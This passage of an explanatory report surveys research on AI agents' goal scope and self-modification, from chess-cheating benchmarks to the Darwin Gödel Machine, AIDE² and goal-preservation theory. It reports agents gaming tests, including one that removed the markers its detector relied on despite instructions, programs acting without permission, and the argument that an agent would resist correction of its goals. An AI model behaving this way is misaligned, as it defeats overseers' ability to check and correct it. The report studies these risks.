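| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

All nine models had the same opportunity to cheat in the same games, and their cheating rates cover the whole range. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated in the games, but it cheated every time in four other kinds of task, which involved writing, drawing, images or business documents, so its zero doesn't reflect a general habit of honest work. Even Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of the mathematical research tasks. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planted.

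The software around the model also matters. Each model in the table ran in its own developer's agent program. When the researchers moved six models into one general-purpose program, Muse Spark's rate in board games rose from 50% to 94% and GPT-6 Astra's from 25% to 57.5%. The rate for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model than Opus 5.5, rose from 0% to 26%, while Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%.

It is debatable whether asking an engine for help is cheating here, since the prompt didn't forbid it. Phan and colleagues rely on common sense, like an interviewer who expects candidates to do their own work without listing every way to avoid it. That seems fair for a tournament that evaluates playing ability. But an agent told to win and encouraged to explore might assume the service was there for it to use. The published rate also doesn't separate agents that asked for advice from agents that altered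 the game, which is harder to excuse. Whether the behavior counts as cheating matters little for goal scope, because either way the agent influenced the game through an action other than a move, which Stockfish has no means of doing.

### What one sentence can change

Phan and colleagues also repeated another group's chess test, in which an agent played Stockfish and could reach a second engine on the same computer. The test's stated purpose in the original prompt was to measure the agent's ability to "beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". They changed this to "chess ability with other players" and changed nothing else. GPT-6 Astra's use of the second engine fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero. Each figure is based on 20 games.

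The models and their tools had not changed. Phan and colleagues argue that the task as first worded was obviously impossible, since no language model can beat the best engines by itself, and that the wording left the agent unsure what the user wanted. An agent might reasonably have concluded that the test was to find some way to win.

Direct instructions reduced cheating more in some models than in others. When reminded to solve the problem themselves, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never cheated at chess, but Muse Spark still cheated in 27% of games and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 73%. Telling them "Don't cheat!" gave similar results, with Gemini cheating in 87% of games.

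In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) found a comparable effect of wording in a much simpler test. Three language models read a description of a tic-tac-toe game that they could not win, because O could complete either of two diagonals and X, the model's side, could block only one. The description listed the game's files and the available commands, including one for editing files. Each model then named the action it would take. There was no actual game, and no program carried out the action. The table gives the percentage of answers that proposed editing a file.

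| Instruction to the model | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim to win | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Never consider a losing move | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| You are evil; aim to win | 11 | 75 | 48 | 44.7 |
| Do anything to succeed | 28 | 62 | 36 | 42 |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63 | 80 | 81 | 74.7 |

When the models were told never to consider a losing move, they mostly left the game alone or quit. They quit in 51% to 66% of cases. Each instruction seems to have changed which actions the model treated as part of the task. Malmqvist acknowledges that listing the edit command may have suggested the idea, that models may act differently when something real is at stake, and that there were no human answers for comparison. A person told to be creative in an imaginary, hopeless game might well propose the edit too.

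### Does better planning widen a goal by itself?

These experiments bear on a larger disagreement about what determines the scope of a system's goals. One view is that scope grows with general planning ability, so any sufficiently capable planner will pursue goals beyond its task. The other is that scope comes from what people give the system, including its tools, training and instructions.

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a real conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, sets out a strong version of the first view. Planning toward outcomes is a simple and effective way to achieve almost anything, so anything good at achieving things will tend to do something like it. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of the promising ones would involve gathering resources and power, since these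 help with nearly everything. Most ways of gathering power would harm people, because human values are complicated and a plan is unlikely to respect them by accident.

On this argument, building an AI that can only suggest plans doesn't help much, because the danger comes from the search for a plan that works, whoever carries it out. A careful researcher could read the plans and reject the harmful ones, but would have to recognize them, and might have to read a great many before finding a good one.

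A reader of the dialogue tested the argument by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a grandmaster at chess to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, although its structure is the same, so it must depend on something about the task that it doesn't mention. The reader asked what makes curing cancer one of the dangerous tasks.

Other readers suggested that the answer depends on how hard the task is and how closely it is tied to the rest of the world. Chess is safe because programmers can describe the whole space of moves and restrict the search to it. One reader added that a person told to be the best at chess would get a copy of Stockfish instead of studying the game, and that a general AI might do the same. GPT-6 Astra did roughly that when it used the second engine in the repeated chess test.

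Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, was also on the list, and some readers thought a safe system could probably do it because mathematics is so isolated. But some of the AI systems that now settle old mathematical problems are general-purpose. Phan and colleagues mention the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials open since 1939, which Claude Fable 5 and the mathematician Levent Alpöge disproved with a counterexample in July 2026. People also use Claude for programming and office work. So the first system to manage an isolated task may not be a narrow one, even though it was in chess.

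There is some evidence that ability matters. In *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, describes its hypothesis that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning would be more likely than earlier models to push past obstacles to a goal. It tested this by having OpenAI's o1 and other models play chess against Stockfish. It reported that reasoning models often bypassed normal play by default, while older language models did so only after a hint that normal play wouldn't work. Critics objected that a model given access to the files and told to win had broken no clear rule. In CheatBench, which used four kinds of task, none of them board games, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted opportunities to cheat than three newer models did, and took fewer of those they found.

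An agent needs some ability to notice an engine it could use, but that ability doesn't determine what it does next. GPT-5 cheated in 95% of creative writing tasks, while the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. In Malmqvist's test, o3-mini proposed to edit files about twice as often as o1 over all six instructions (37.1% against 17.5%). Malmqvist connects this with o3-mini's focus on reasoning, but o1 is also a reasoning model, and o3-mini is the smaller of the two. The effect of a single sentence on GPT-6 Astra is even harder to explain by ability, because the model's ability was the same in both versions.

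For present systems, the second view fits the evidence better. Stockfish plans many moves ahead but pursues nothing beyond the board, because it has no actions outside the game and no model of anything else. Language-model agents can act outside the game, and whether they do varies with their training, the software around them and the wording of the task. The comparison can't fully separate these causes, since developers don't publish enough about training to show why Grok 4.7 cheated in every board game and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

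The first view is mainly about harder tasks, though, and a chess puzzle tests it only weakly. The agents in CheatBench started from winning positions, so they could have won honestly. But to found a large company, an agent has to spend money, hire people and persuade customers, and the same actions would help an agent gather power for some other end. Developers keep a chess engine safe by leaving such actions out, but they couldn't do that for an agent that needs them. They would have to rely on the agent's score and training to keep its goal narrow.

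## What happens when systems revise their own heuristics and code?

If developers rely on an agent's score and training to keep its goal narrow, it matters whether the agent can change either while it works. Most of the planners described so far can't. Engineers freeze AlphaZero's network before a match and decide when to train it again. Of the systems that do continue to revise themselves, some alter individual heuristics, some rewrite the code of a whole agent, and a few also rewrite the procedure that produces the rewrites.

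### Heuristics that edit heuristics

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts by modifying and combining the ones it already had. It started from set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that after about 200 discoveries the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics suited sets but not numbers, and that a better program would have to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts.

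Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes the program that followed AM. AM made small edits to the code that defined mathematical concepts, but the same edits almost always ruined a heuristic. EURISKO therefore stores each heuristic as a record with dozens of named slots, including its conditions, its actions, its creator and its "Worth", a number from 0 to 1,000. Changing one slot usually gives another meaningful rule. Concepts are stored in the same form, so a heuristic that edits concepts can also edit heuristics.

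EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The program designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. For example, enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, and over many battles the energy gun's Worth score fell from 500 to 100. Its fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers changed the rules, and a very different EURISKO fleet won in 1982.

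Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so the program designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Tricks like this would be useless in a real navy, but they were legal in the tournament, which Lenat wanted to win.

EURISKO ran for about 500 hours on mathematics and produced 200 interesting concepts, including 11 valuable new heuristics. One is to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it even once. Lenat had also stored the program's control code in editable records so that EURISKO could improve it, but its attempts always caused bugs.

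Each morning, Lenat himself removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the 1981 win. His supervision mattered because a heuristic could gain Worth without being useful. Johnson reports that during one run, a new heuristic's Worth kept rising although it did nothing of value. The heuristic searched for the concepts with the highest Worth and entered its own name as their creator. As Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg explain, this credit would cause the program to use the heuristic more often.

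EURISKO's scores for its heuristics depended on a record that the heuristics could edit. The program generated many altered heuristics, and one that raised its own score was likely to last until Lenat removed it. A heuristic could therefore raise its score without having a goal of its own.

Soar, a problem-solving system developed by John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom in the 1980s, revises itself in a more restricted way. When its rules don't settle what to do next, it sets up a subgoal and works out an answer, often by looking ahead. *Chunking* then traces which facts the answer depended on and stores a new rule with those facts as its conditions. A robot at A on the delivery map might look ahead and find that the road to D is the best way to G. The next time it is at A and has to reach G, the stored rule selects D without a search.

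If the robot's reasoning used the destination, the destination becomes one of the rule's conditions, so the rule doesn't apply when the robot has a different goal. A list of estimates made for G, by contrast, gives an answer whatever the destination. A rule learned from a mistaken map will still be wrong. Soar can't rewrite its chunking mechanism, and in its basic form it stores results without testing whether they are useful.

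### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let a coding agent rewrite all the code around its language model, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its work. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version relies on tests instead:

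1. An archive starts with a single agent, which can run commands and replace whole files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive at random. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are more likely to be parents, but every agent has some chance.
3. A fixed procedure uses the parent's test logs to propose one improvement, and the parent edits a copy of its own code to add it.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then more if it does well.
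5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of problems in existing software projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model did not change during either run, so the gains came from the code around it. One edit let the agent replace a single passage instead of a whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and ask a model to choose the best result.

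The archive mattered because a useful change can lower the score at first. The best agent's ancestry includes two versions that scored below their parents. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, a bad edit made later improvements harder. When they used the first agent to make every edit, progress soon slowed. The improvements also worked with a newer model. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5%.

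### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault. When its input was very long, the language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none.

To detect imitated tool calls, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Agents earned up to one point for avoiding imitations, and agents with no imitations could earn a second point for using tools every time they called the model.

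One agent scored 1.67 after its ancestors had tried several remedies, such as deleting imaginary tool calls from the text. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two edits. It had removed the markers that the detector relied on, although its instructions said not to change them, so the fault remained but was no longer detected.

The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-editing, and found that this kind of trick was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code wasn't enough, because the detector relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. EURISKO had a similar weakness, since its heuristics could edit the records that determined their Worth.

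### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at improving itself partly because both its tests and its self-edits are programming tasks. This wouldn't work if the tests involved writing poetry, since getting better at poetry doesn't necessarily make an agent better at editing code. People wrote the procedure that proposes each improvement, and the agent can't change it.

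*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that procedure editable. A *hyperagent* is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The archive works much as before. In the main experiments, the language models, the tasks, the tests and the rule for choosing parents remained fixed, though the researchers also tried letting the system revise that rule.

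On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the earlier system's. The differences were larger on two other tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

| Task | First agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Same system, adapted by hand to the task | Hyperagents |
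|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting paper decisions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.590 | 0.710 |
| Writing robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.348 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the original system, but their lead over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant. The first agent's score of zero on paper decisions is also misleading. Its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer.

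The edits to the meta agent included a record of scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. According to one entry, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many. The entry included a suggestion to combine generation 55's critical reasoning with generation 64's better balance. Notes like this can help with almost any task.

The researchers tested whether such improvements carry over by moving hyperagents from these two tasks to the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to improve the task agent. The original meta agent reached a median score of 0, while the transferred hyperagents reached 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave a gain of 0.100, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent's better editing.

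Transferred hyperagents had a much smaller advantage when the meta agent could keep revising itself. After 200 rounds, they scored 0.640 and hyperagents that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The transferred skill is therefore better evidence of a head start than of progress that keeps accelerating.

### Less reward gaming along one lineage

The agent that removed its markers was *reward gaming*, which means scoring well on the measure of a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, found that reward gaming became less common in one run, even though repeated selection for high scores might be expected to make it more common.

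The AIDE² system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code within a fixed budget. It receives a public score for each attempt and then submits one solution, which the system grades on hidden data. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite if the rewritten agent's average hidden grade is the best so far. Over eight days, the system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human, a research agent that people had developed over two years, scored 0.749.

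The researchers then tested for reward gaming by having the agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, a kind of task not used in the selection. The agents saw only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers inserted the programs into the code that trains three neural networks and checked how much of the speed gain remained in 38 combinations of program and network.

| Research agent | Rate of reward gaming |
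|---|---|
| First version | 55% |
| Version 47 | 39% |
| Version 85, the last one accepted | 32% |
| AIDE-human | 39% |

These percentages are about 21, 15, 12 and 15 of the 38 combinations. The fall from 21 to 12 is substantial, but the final version beats the human-designed agent by only about three combinations, and both evolved versions come from a single run.

Srikanth and colleagues can't say which rewrites caused the decline. Version 85 includes instructions telling its language model that hidden data will determine the grade and that it should prefer robust solutions. These instructions may have helped. Another safeguard was a penalty meant to avoid lucky high scores, but when the researchers checked the penalty on other tests, it never changed which solution the agent submitted.

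The system did not measure reward gaming when it chose which rewrites to keep. But it favoured agents whose solutions did well on hidden data as well as on the public score, and the graphics test measured something similar. The decline in reward gaming may therefore be a side effect of selecting for solutions that work outside the test the agent can see. A system that selected agents by their public scores might have increased reward gaming.

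In one rewrite, version 85 added a patch to stop a scoring script from crashing on every test case when a single case failed. The fault was real, but an agent that can repair its own grading may also be able to corrupt it.

AIDE² also edited itself in only a limited sense, because AIDE-human made all the rewrites in the main run. The researchers later compared version 47 with AIDE-human as the editor, using three runs of each. The final grades averaged 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for AIDE-human, too close to show which was the better editor.

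### Unsafe programs that stayed in use

Selection can also preserve harmful side effects. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit programs that must check permission before acting. In many experiments, the goal was to make the programs do the same permitted work at lower cost.

Suppose a program checks a user's permission every time it acts, and an edited version saves the permission and checks again only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The edit is safe as long as every change in permission also changes that number. Then the service introduces delegated permission, which somebody else can withdraw without changing the number. After a withdrawal, the edited version keeps acting without permission, while the original would stop.

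The researchers introduced changes like this in 48 editing histories, using archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and another open-source system. Every selected program had passed the full set of tests before the change. In 22 histories, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because the program still had a high score from the old tests, even though the archive contained a correct one each time. All 22 histories came from one editing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate could be very different with other models.

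When the researchers rescored the archives with updated tests, the system selected a correct program in all 48 histories. But rescoring helps only with failures that the tests can detect. On separate tests with new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 without rescoring.

Unsafe programs can also stay in use after failing a test. Many systems replace the current program only when a new version passes, so if every new version fails, the current one keeps running even if it has failed too. The researchers compared this rule with returning to the original program in 14 such cases. All 14 remained unsafe under the rule but became safe when the original program was restored. Returning to an old program works only if it passes the current tests, so the researchers also tried pausing until a program passed.

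The models were also more likely to end with a safe program when they edited the original rather than the failed version. The researchers took 42 programs that had become unsafe and gave the editing models six more generations to repair them. Fourteen were still unsafe at the end when the models edited the failed program, compared with only one when they edited the original. The difference was largest for Qwen3 Coder, one of the three models.

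Self-improvement still helped with these precautions in place. In a longer study, full testing and reverting to previously correct programs each ended with entirely correct programs that needed at least 43% less computation to run on average, not counting the tests. However, the programs were small, and the researchers knew exactly which actions were permitted. Developers of a general research agent would find it much harder to write such complete tests.

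### Changed behaviour and the same score

A rewrite that raises a score can also have side effects, because the system keeps or rejects the whole rewrite. In AIDE², one side effect was probably a lower rate of reward gaming. In the permission experiments, it was reliance on a version number, which was harmless until the rules changed. Nobody directly selected for either change in behaviour, and neither requires a change of goal. An agent can become more careful, or start acting without permission, while pursuing the same task.

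| System | What can change | What stays fixed | What determines which changes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Heuristics, concepts and kinds of slot | In practice, the control code | Worth, simulated battles and Lenat's daily review |
| Soar | The stored rules | The chunking mechanism | Chunking stores results without scoring them |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The language model, the way of proposing edits and the choice of parents | The researchers' programming tests |
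| AIDE² | The research agent's code | The language models, the editing agent and the rule for accepting rewrites | Hidden grades on the researchers' tasks |
| Hyperagents | The agent's code and its way of editing | The language models and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents | The researchers' tests |

None of the three newer systems could choose what it was scored on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external standard. Its own classification also takes the objective as given. The agent that removed the markers interfered with the evidence used to score it, but it was still scored on the same thing. Selection for high scores is enough to explain why that agent did well, without assuming that it wanted something different from its predecessors.

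Training didn't change the language models in these three systems either, so any goals stored in their weights stayed the same. But their prompts could change, and the chess tests in CheatBench showed that a single sentence can alter what a language model tries to do. Version 85's instruction to prefer robust solutions is a small change of this kind. It became part of the agent because the rewrite containing it scored higher on the original tasks.

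Hyperagents also wrote goals for another system, in the form of reward functions that determine what a robot learns to do. During self-improvement, they wrote rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible, and most of the robots trained on those rewards learned to jump. But the researchers chose both tasks and judged the hyperagents by how well the robots did them.

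EURISKO came closest to choosing its own aims. It proposed and ranked its own tasks and could spend days on a topic. It treated a user's request as a high-priority task, not as a command. But Lenat wrote its first rules for judging what was interesting and removed results he didn't like. To find out whether a system would choose a new goal, researchers would have to let it revise the standard it uses to judge its own changes, then see whether it kept the original standard.

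## Would an agent able to rewrite itself keep its goals?

Theorists have studied what an agent would do if it could also rewrite the standard by which it judges its own changes. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that it would nearly always leave that standard alone:

1. An agent chooses actions by how well they serve its present goal.
2. Rewriting its own code is one of those actions, and a capable agent can predict what the rewritten version would do.
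3. A version with a different goal would usually serve the present goal worse.
4. The agent therefore avoids changing its goal and tries to stop others from changing it.

If an arsonist turned a book-loving agent into one that burns books, the later agent would be content with its work. The present agent would still consider the change a disaster, because it cares about books, not about its own future contentment.

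Omohundro allows three exceptions to the third premise. A utility function could refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for having a different function stored in its memory. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its utility function that it never expects to use. An agent might also deter attackers by making itself value revenge and letting them see the change. Omohundro thinks only the last is at all likely in practice.

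The argument also implies that an agent would keep the goal its programmers actually wrote, which may not be the one they intended. A chess robot whose goal is to increase the number in a register that counts its wins can add to the register directly, but doing so would achieve nothing for a robot whose goal is to win games.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that means-end rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This is a reasonable objection to calling a change of goal irrational. It is a weaker objection to the prediction that agents that maximize utility will keep their goals, because such an agent has to choose the change while it still has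 the old goal, and the change scores badly by that goal.

### A machine that needs a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a design that applies this kind of judgement to every change. The machine's program has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function, which is typically

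$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \,\middle|\, s, Env\right]$$

- $s$ is the machine's present state, including its program.
- $Env$ is the state of the environment.
- $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, and $T$ is the end of the machine's life.

The search produces pairs of a possible rewrite and a proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that doing so now gives higher utility than leaving its code as it is. If it leaves its code alone, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite, so the proof has to account for that possibility. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total reward from 100 to 110, but further searching would raise it to 115. The machine can't prove that it should rewrite itself now, so it keeps searching.

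A rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher and the utility function. But the machine must first prove that the rewrite is better according to its present utility function, so it adopts a new goal only if doing so serves the old one.

The design has serious drawbacks. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine will miss some real improvements because it can't prove they are useful. With limited time and memory, it will miss many more. A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms, so a machine with a false axiom about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

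### Three ways to value a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems. In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: an ordinary action, and the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
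- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now.
- A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present utility function and predicts how its changed self would act.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a program. A bug in the program lets the agent type a command that makes its utility function return 1, the maximum, whatever happens.

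For example, suppose that each step is one game, a win has a utility of 1, the agent wins 60% of its games and the discount factor is 0.9. A utility of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so playing on as before has an expected total of 0.6 × 10 = 6. After the change, the agent values all moves equally, so suppose it plays carelessly and always loses. It still plays the current game as before, because the change affects its behaviour only from the next step.

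| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects a perfect score forever. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep receiving that score. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the options, because it imagines itself still winning 60% of its games after the change. It might accidentally replace its utility function or damage its own circuits. The realistic agent foresees the games it would lose after the change and counts them as losses.

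Foresight alone would not be enough to make an agent keep its goals. Everitt and colleagues note that a hedonistic agent that correctly predicted its later play would still make the change, because it would score that play with the new function. Judging by present utility isn't enough either, as the ignorant agent shows.

For realistic agents, they proved that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, in every situation the agent reaches. Suppose the present version considers a successor that would choose badly after some observation. Every possible observation has some probability in the model, so this successor has a lower expected value than staying the same, and the agent rejects it. The same reasoning applies to each later version. The theorem permits harmless changes, such as faster code that makes the same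 choices.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a related result for an agent that changes itself only for a strict improvement. Its policy already picks the best available action and successor at every point, so no other policy can be strictly better, and the agent never changes. This result depends largely on the rule that the agent doesn't switch to a policy it considers equally good. Everitt and colleagues, whose own theorem doesn't need this rule, point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, because the rule prevents them from making changes they wrongly consider harmless.

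### What the guarantee leaves out

Both proofs assume that the environment doesn't respond to the agent's code. That assumption excludes Omohundro's case of deterrence, in which other agents inspect an agent's utility function and act on what they find. An agent that people or other programs can inspect might therefore have a good reason to change its goal.

The guarantee also covers only the utility function, not the information that goes into it. The chess agent's original function returns the reward that the chess program reports. A realistic agent would leave this function alone, but it might alter the chess program to report a win after every move. The coding agent did something similar when it removed the markers its detector relied on.

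Finally, a realistic agent is safe only for the goal it starts with. If that goal is wrong, the agent will resist its developers' attempts to correct it. If developers intend it to learn better values over time, it may rewrite itself to stop learning, because the later values look worse by its present ones. Everitt and colleagues list both as unsolved problems.

### Small errors that grow

Realistic agents in these proofs always choose the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that fall slightly short of this in one of four ways. An agent may choose actions slightly worse than the best, or it may choose perfectly but with a slightly wrong utility function, wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor.

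The table gives the most that three of these agents can lose, measured from step $t$ onward. The numbers in the last column are calculated with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 and an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, and the most any agent could gain is 10.

| What is imperfect | Meaning of $\varepsilon$ | Bound on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of actions | Total utility the first choice may give up | $\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |
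| Utility function | Largest error in the utility of a step | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 |
| Beliefs | Largest error in a probability | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 1.7 |

Only imperfect choice gets worse with time, and it does so exponentially, because the agent discounts future losses. With a discount factor of 0.9, a loss of 10 at step 67 counts for less than 0.01 at step 1, because the agent multiplies it by 0.9 sixty-six times. An agent that tolerates an error of 0.01 can therefore install a successor that works well for 66 steps and then achieves nothing. An agent that can't rewrite itself, and that stays within 0.01 of the best choice in every situation, never loses more than 0.01. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound on the agent's loss takes about 900 steps to reach its maximum.

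The other agents don't deteriorate, because each preserves its slightly wrong knowledge. Their loss stays constant, but it can still be large. Suppose an agent uses a discount factor of 0.9 when the correct one is 0.99. It would rather receive a reward of 1 in each of its first seven steps than the same reward in every later step. With the correct factor, the first option is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

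These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. With the agent's discounting applied, the loss never exceeds 0.01. The loss matters to people who care about the distant future and included discounting only to make planning easier, which is a common reason to use it. Telling the agent about its weakness might not help, because it would reason about that weakness with the same imperfect judgement.

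### What no automatic check can decide

An agent that reasons without error still needs a way to tell whether a rewrite is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can always judge this correctly.

The check receives the current program and a proposed replacement, and it must always stop and either accept or reject. It is *sound* if every replacement it accepts is better, and *complete* if it accepts every better replacement. For simplicity, a program in the proof scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise.

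Suppose the current program outputs 0, so its score is 0. A replacement could run the check on itself, then output 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. If the check accepts the replacement, the replacement is no improvement, so the check is unsound. If the check rejects it, the replacement is an improvement, so the check is incomplete. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

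Moser and colleagues extended the result to a procedure that only has to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains at least one. Letting the check make random choices doesn't help either, if it has to be right at least two-thirds of the time on every pair of programs.

A check on self-rewrites is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Schmidhuber's machine is sound if its axioms are true, but Moser and colleagues show that any such proof-based check misses infinitely many improvements. The theorem limits what a check can guarantee, but it doesn't rule out self-improvement, and it doesn't apply to decisions that people make.

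Time limits remove the paradox. If each program gets a fixed number of steps and the list of proposals is finite, a check can simply run them all. The troublesome replacement fails, because it would have to run the whole check inside itself and would run out of time. But the guarantee then covers only a proxy, the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of rewrites in which the proxy rises at every step while the true score falls. With six tasks, it goes as follows:

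| Version | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First rewrite | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Second rewrite | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Third rewrite | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each rewrite speeds up one task and ruins another that didn't count because it already exceeded the time limit. None of the programs tries to fool the check, and the standard stays the same. An agent could therefore keep its standard unchanged and still get worse at what the standard was meant to measure. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss here.

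### When goals and heuristics are the same thing

The results about goal preservation concern agents that have a utility function. Trained networks seldom have an identifiable one. We can always invent a utility function that fits whatever an agent does, as Shah did for the twitching robot, and Everitt and colleagues use the same construction. But then any change in the agent's behavior counts as a change of goal, even if the agent has only learned a better chess opening, so this description doesn't distinguish a new goal from a better method.

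The same difficulty could arise in practice if an agent's goals are spread through its learned heuristics. Suppose an assistant has learned to ask before it deletes a file. The habit may be just a way to avoid mistakes, in which case an edit that removes it to save time improves the assistant's method. But if the habit is part of what the assistant values, such as respect for the user's wishes, the same edit changes its goal. Because the assistant has no separate statement of its goal to consult, it has to judge the edit with its other heuristics, some of which earlier edits may have changed. Even if every version approves only edits that seem minor to it, the final version might do things the original would have rejected.

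Omohundro expects agents to avoid this by working out exactly what their goals are before they change anything else. An explicit goal would be easier to protect, but writing it down is also a self-modification. If the agent leaves something out, it will then protect the incomplete version. An agent whose values depend on context would find it especially hard to summarize them accurately.

### Stepping back from a failing plan

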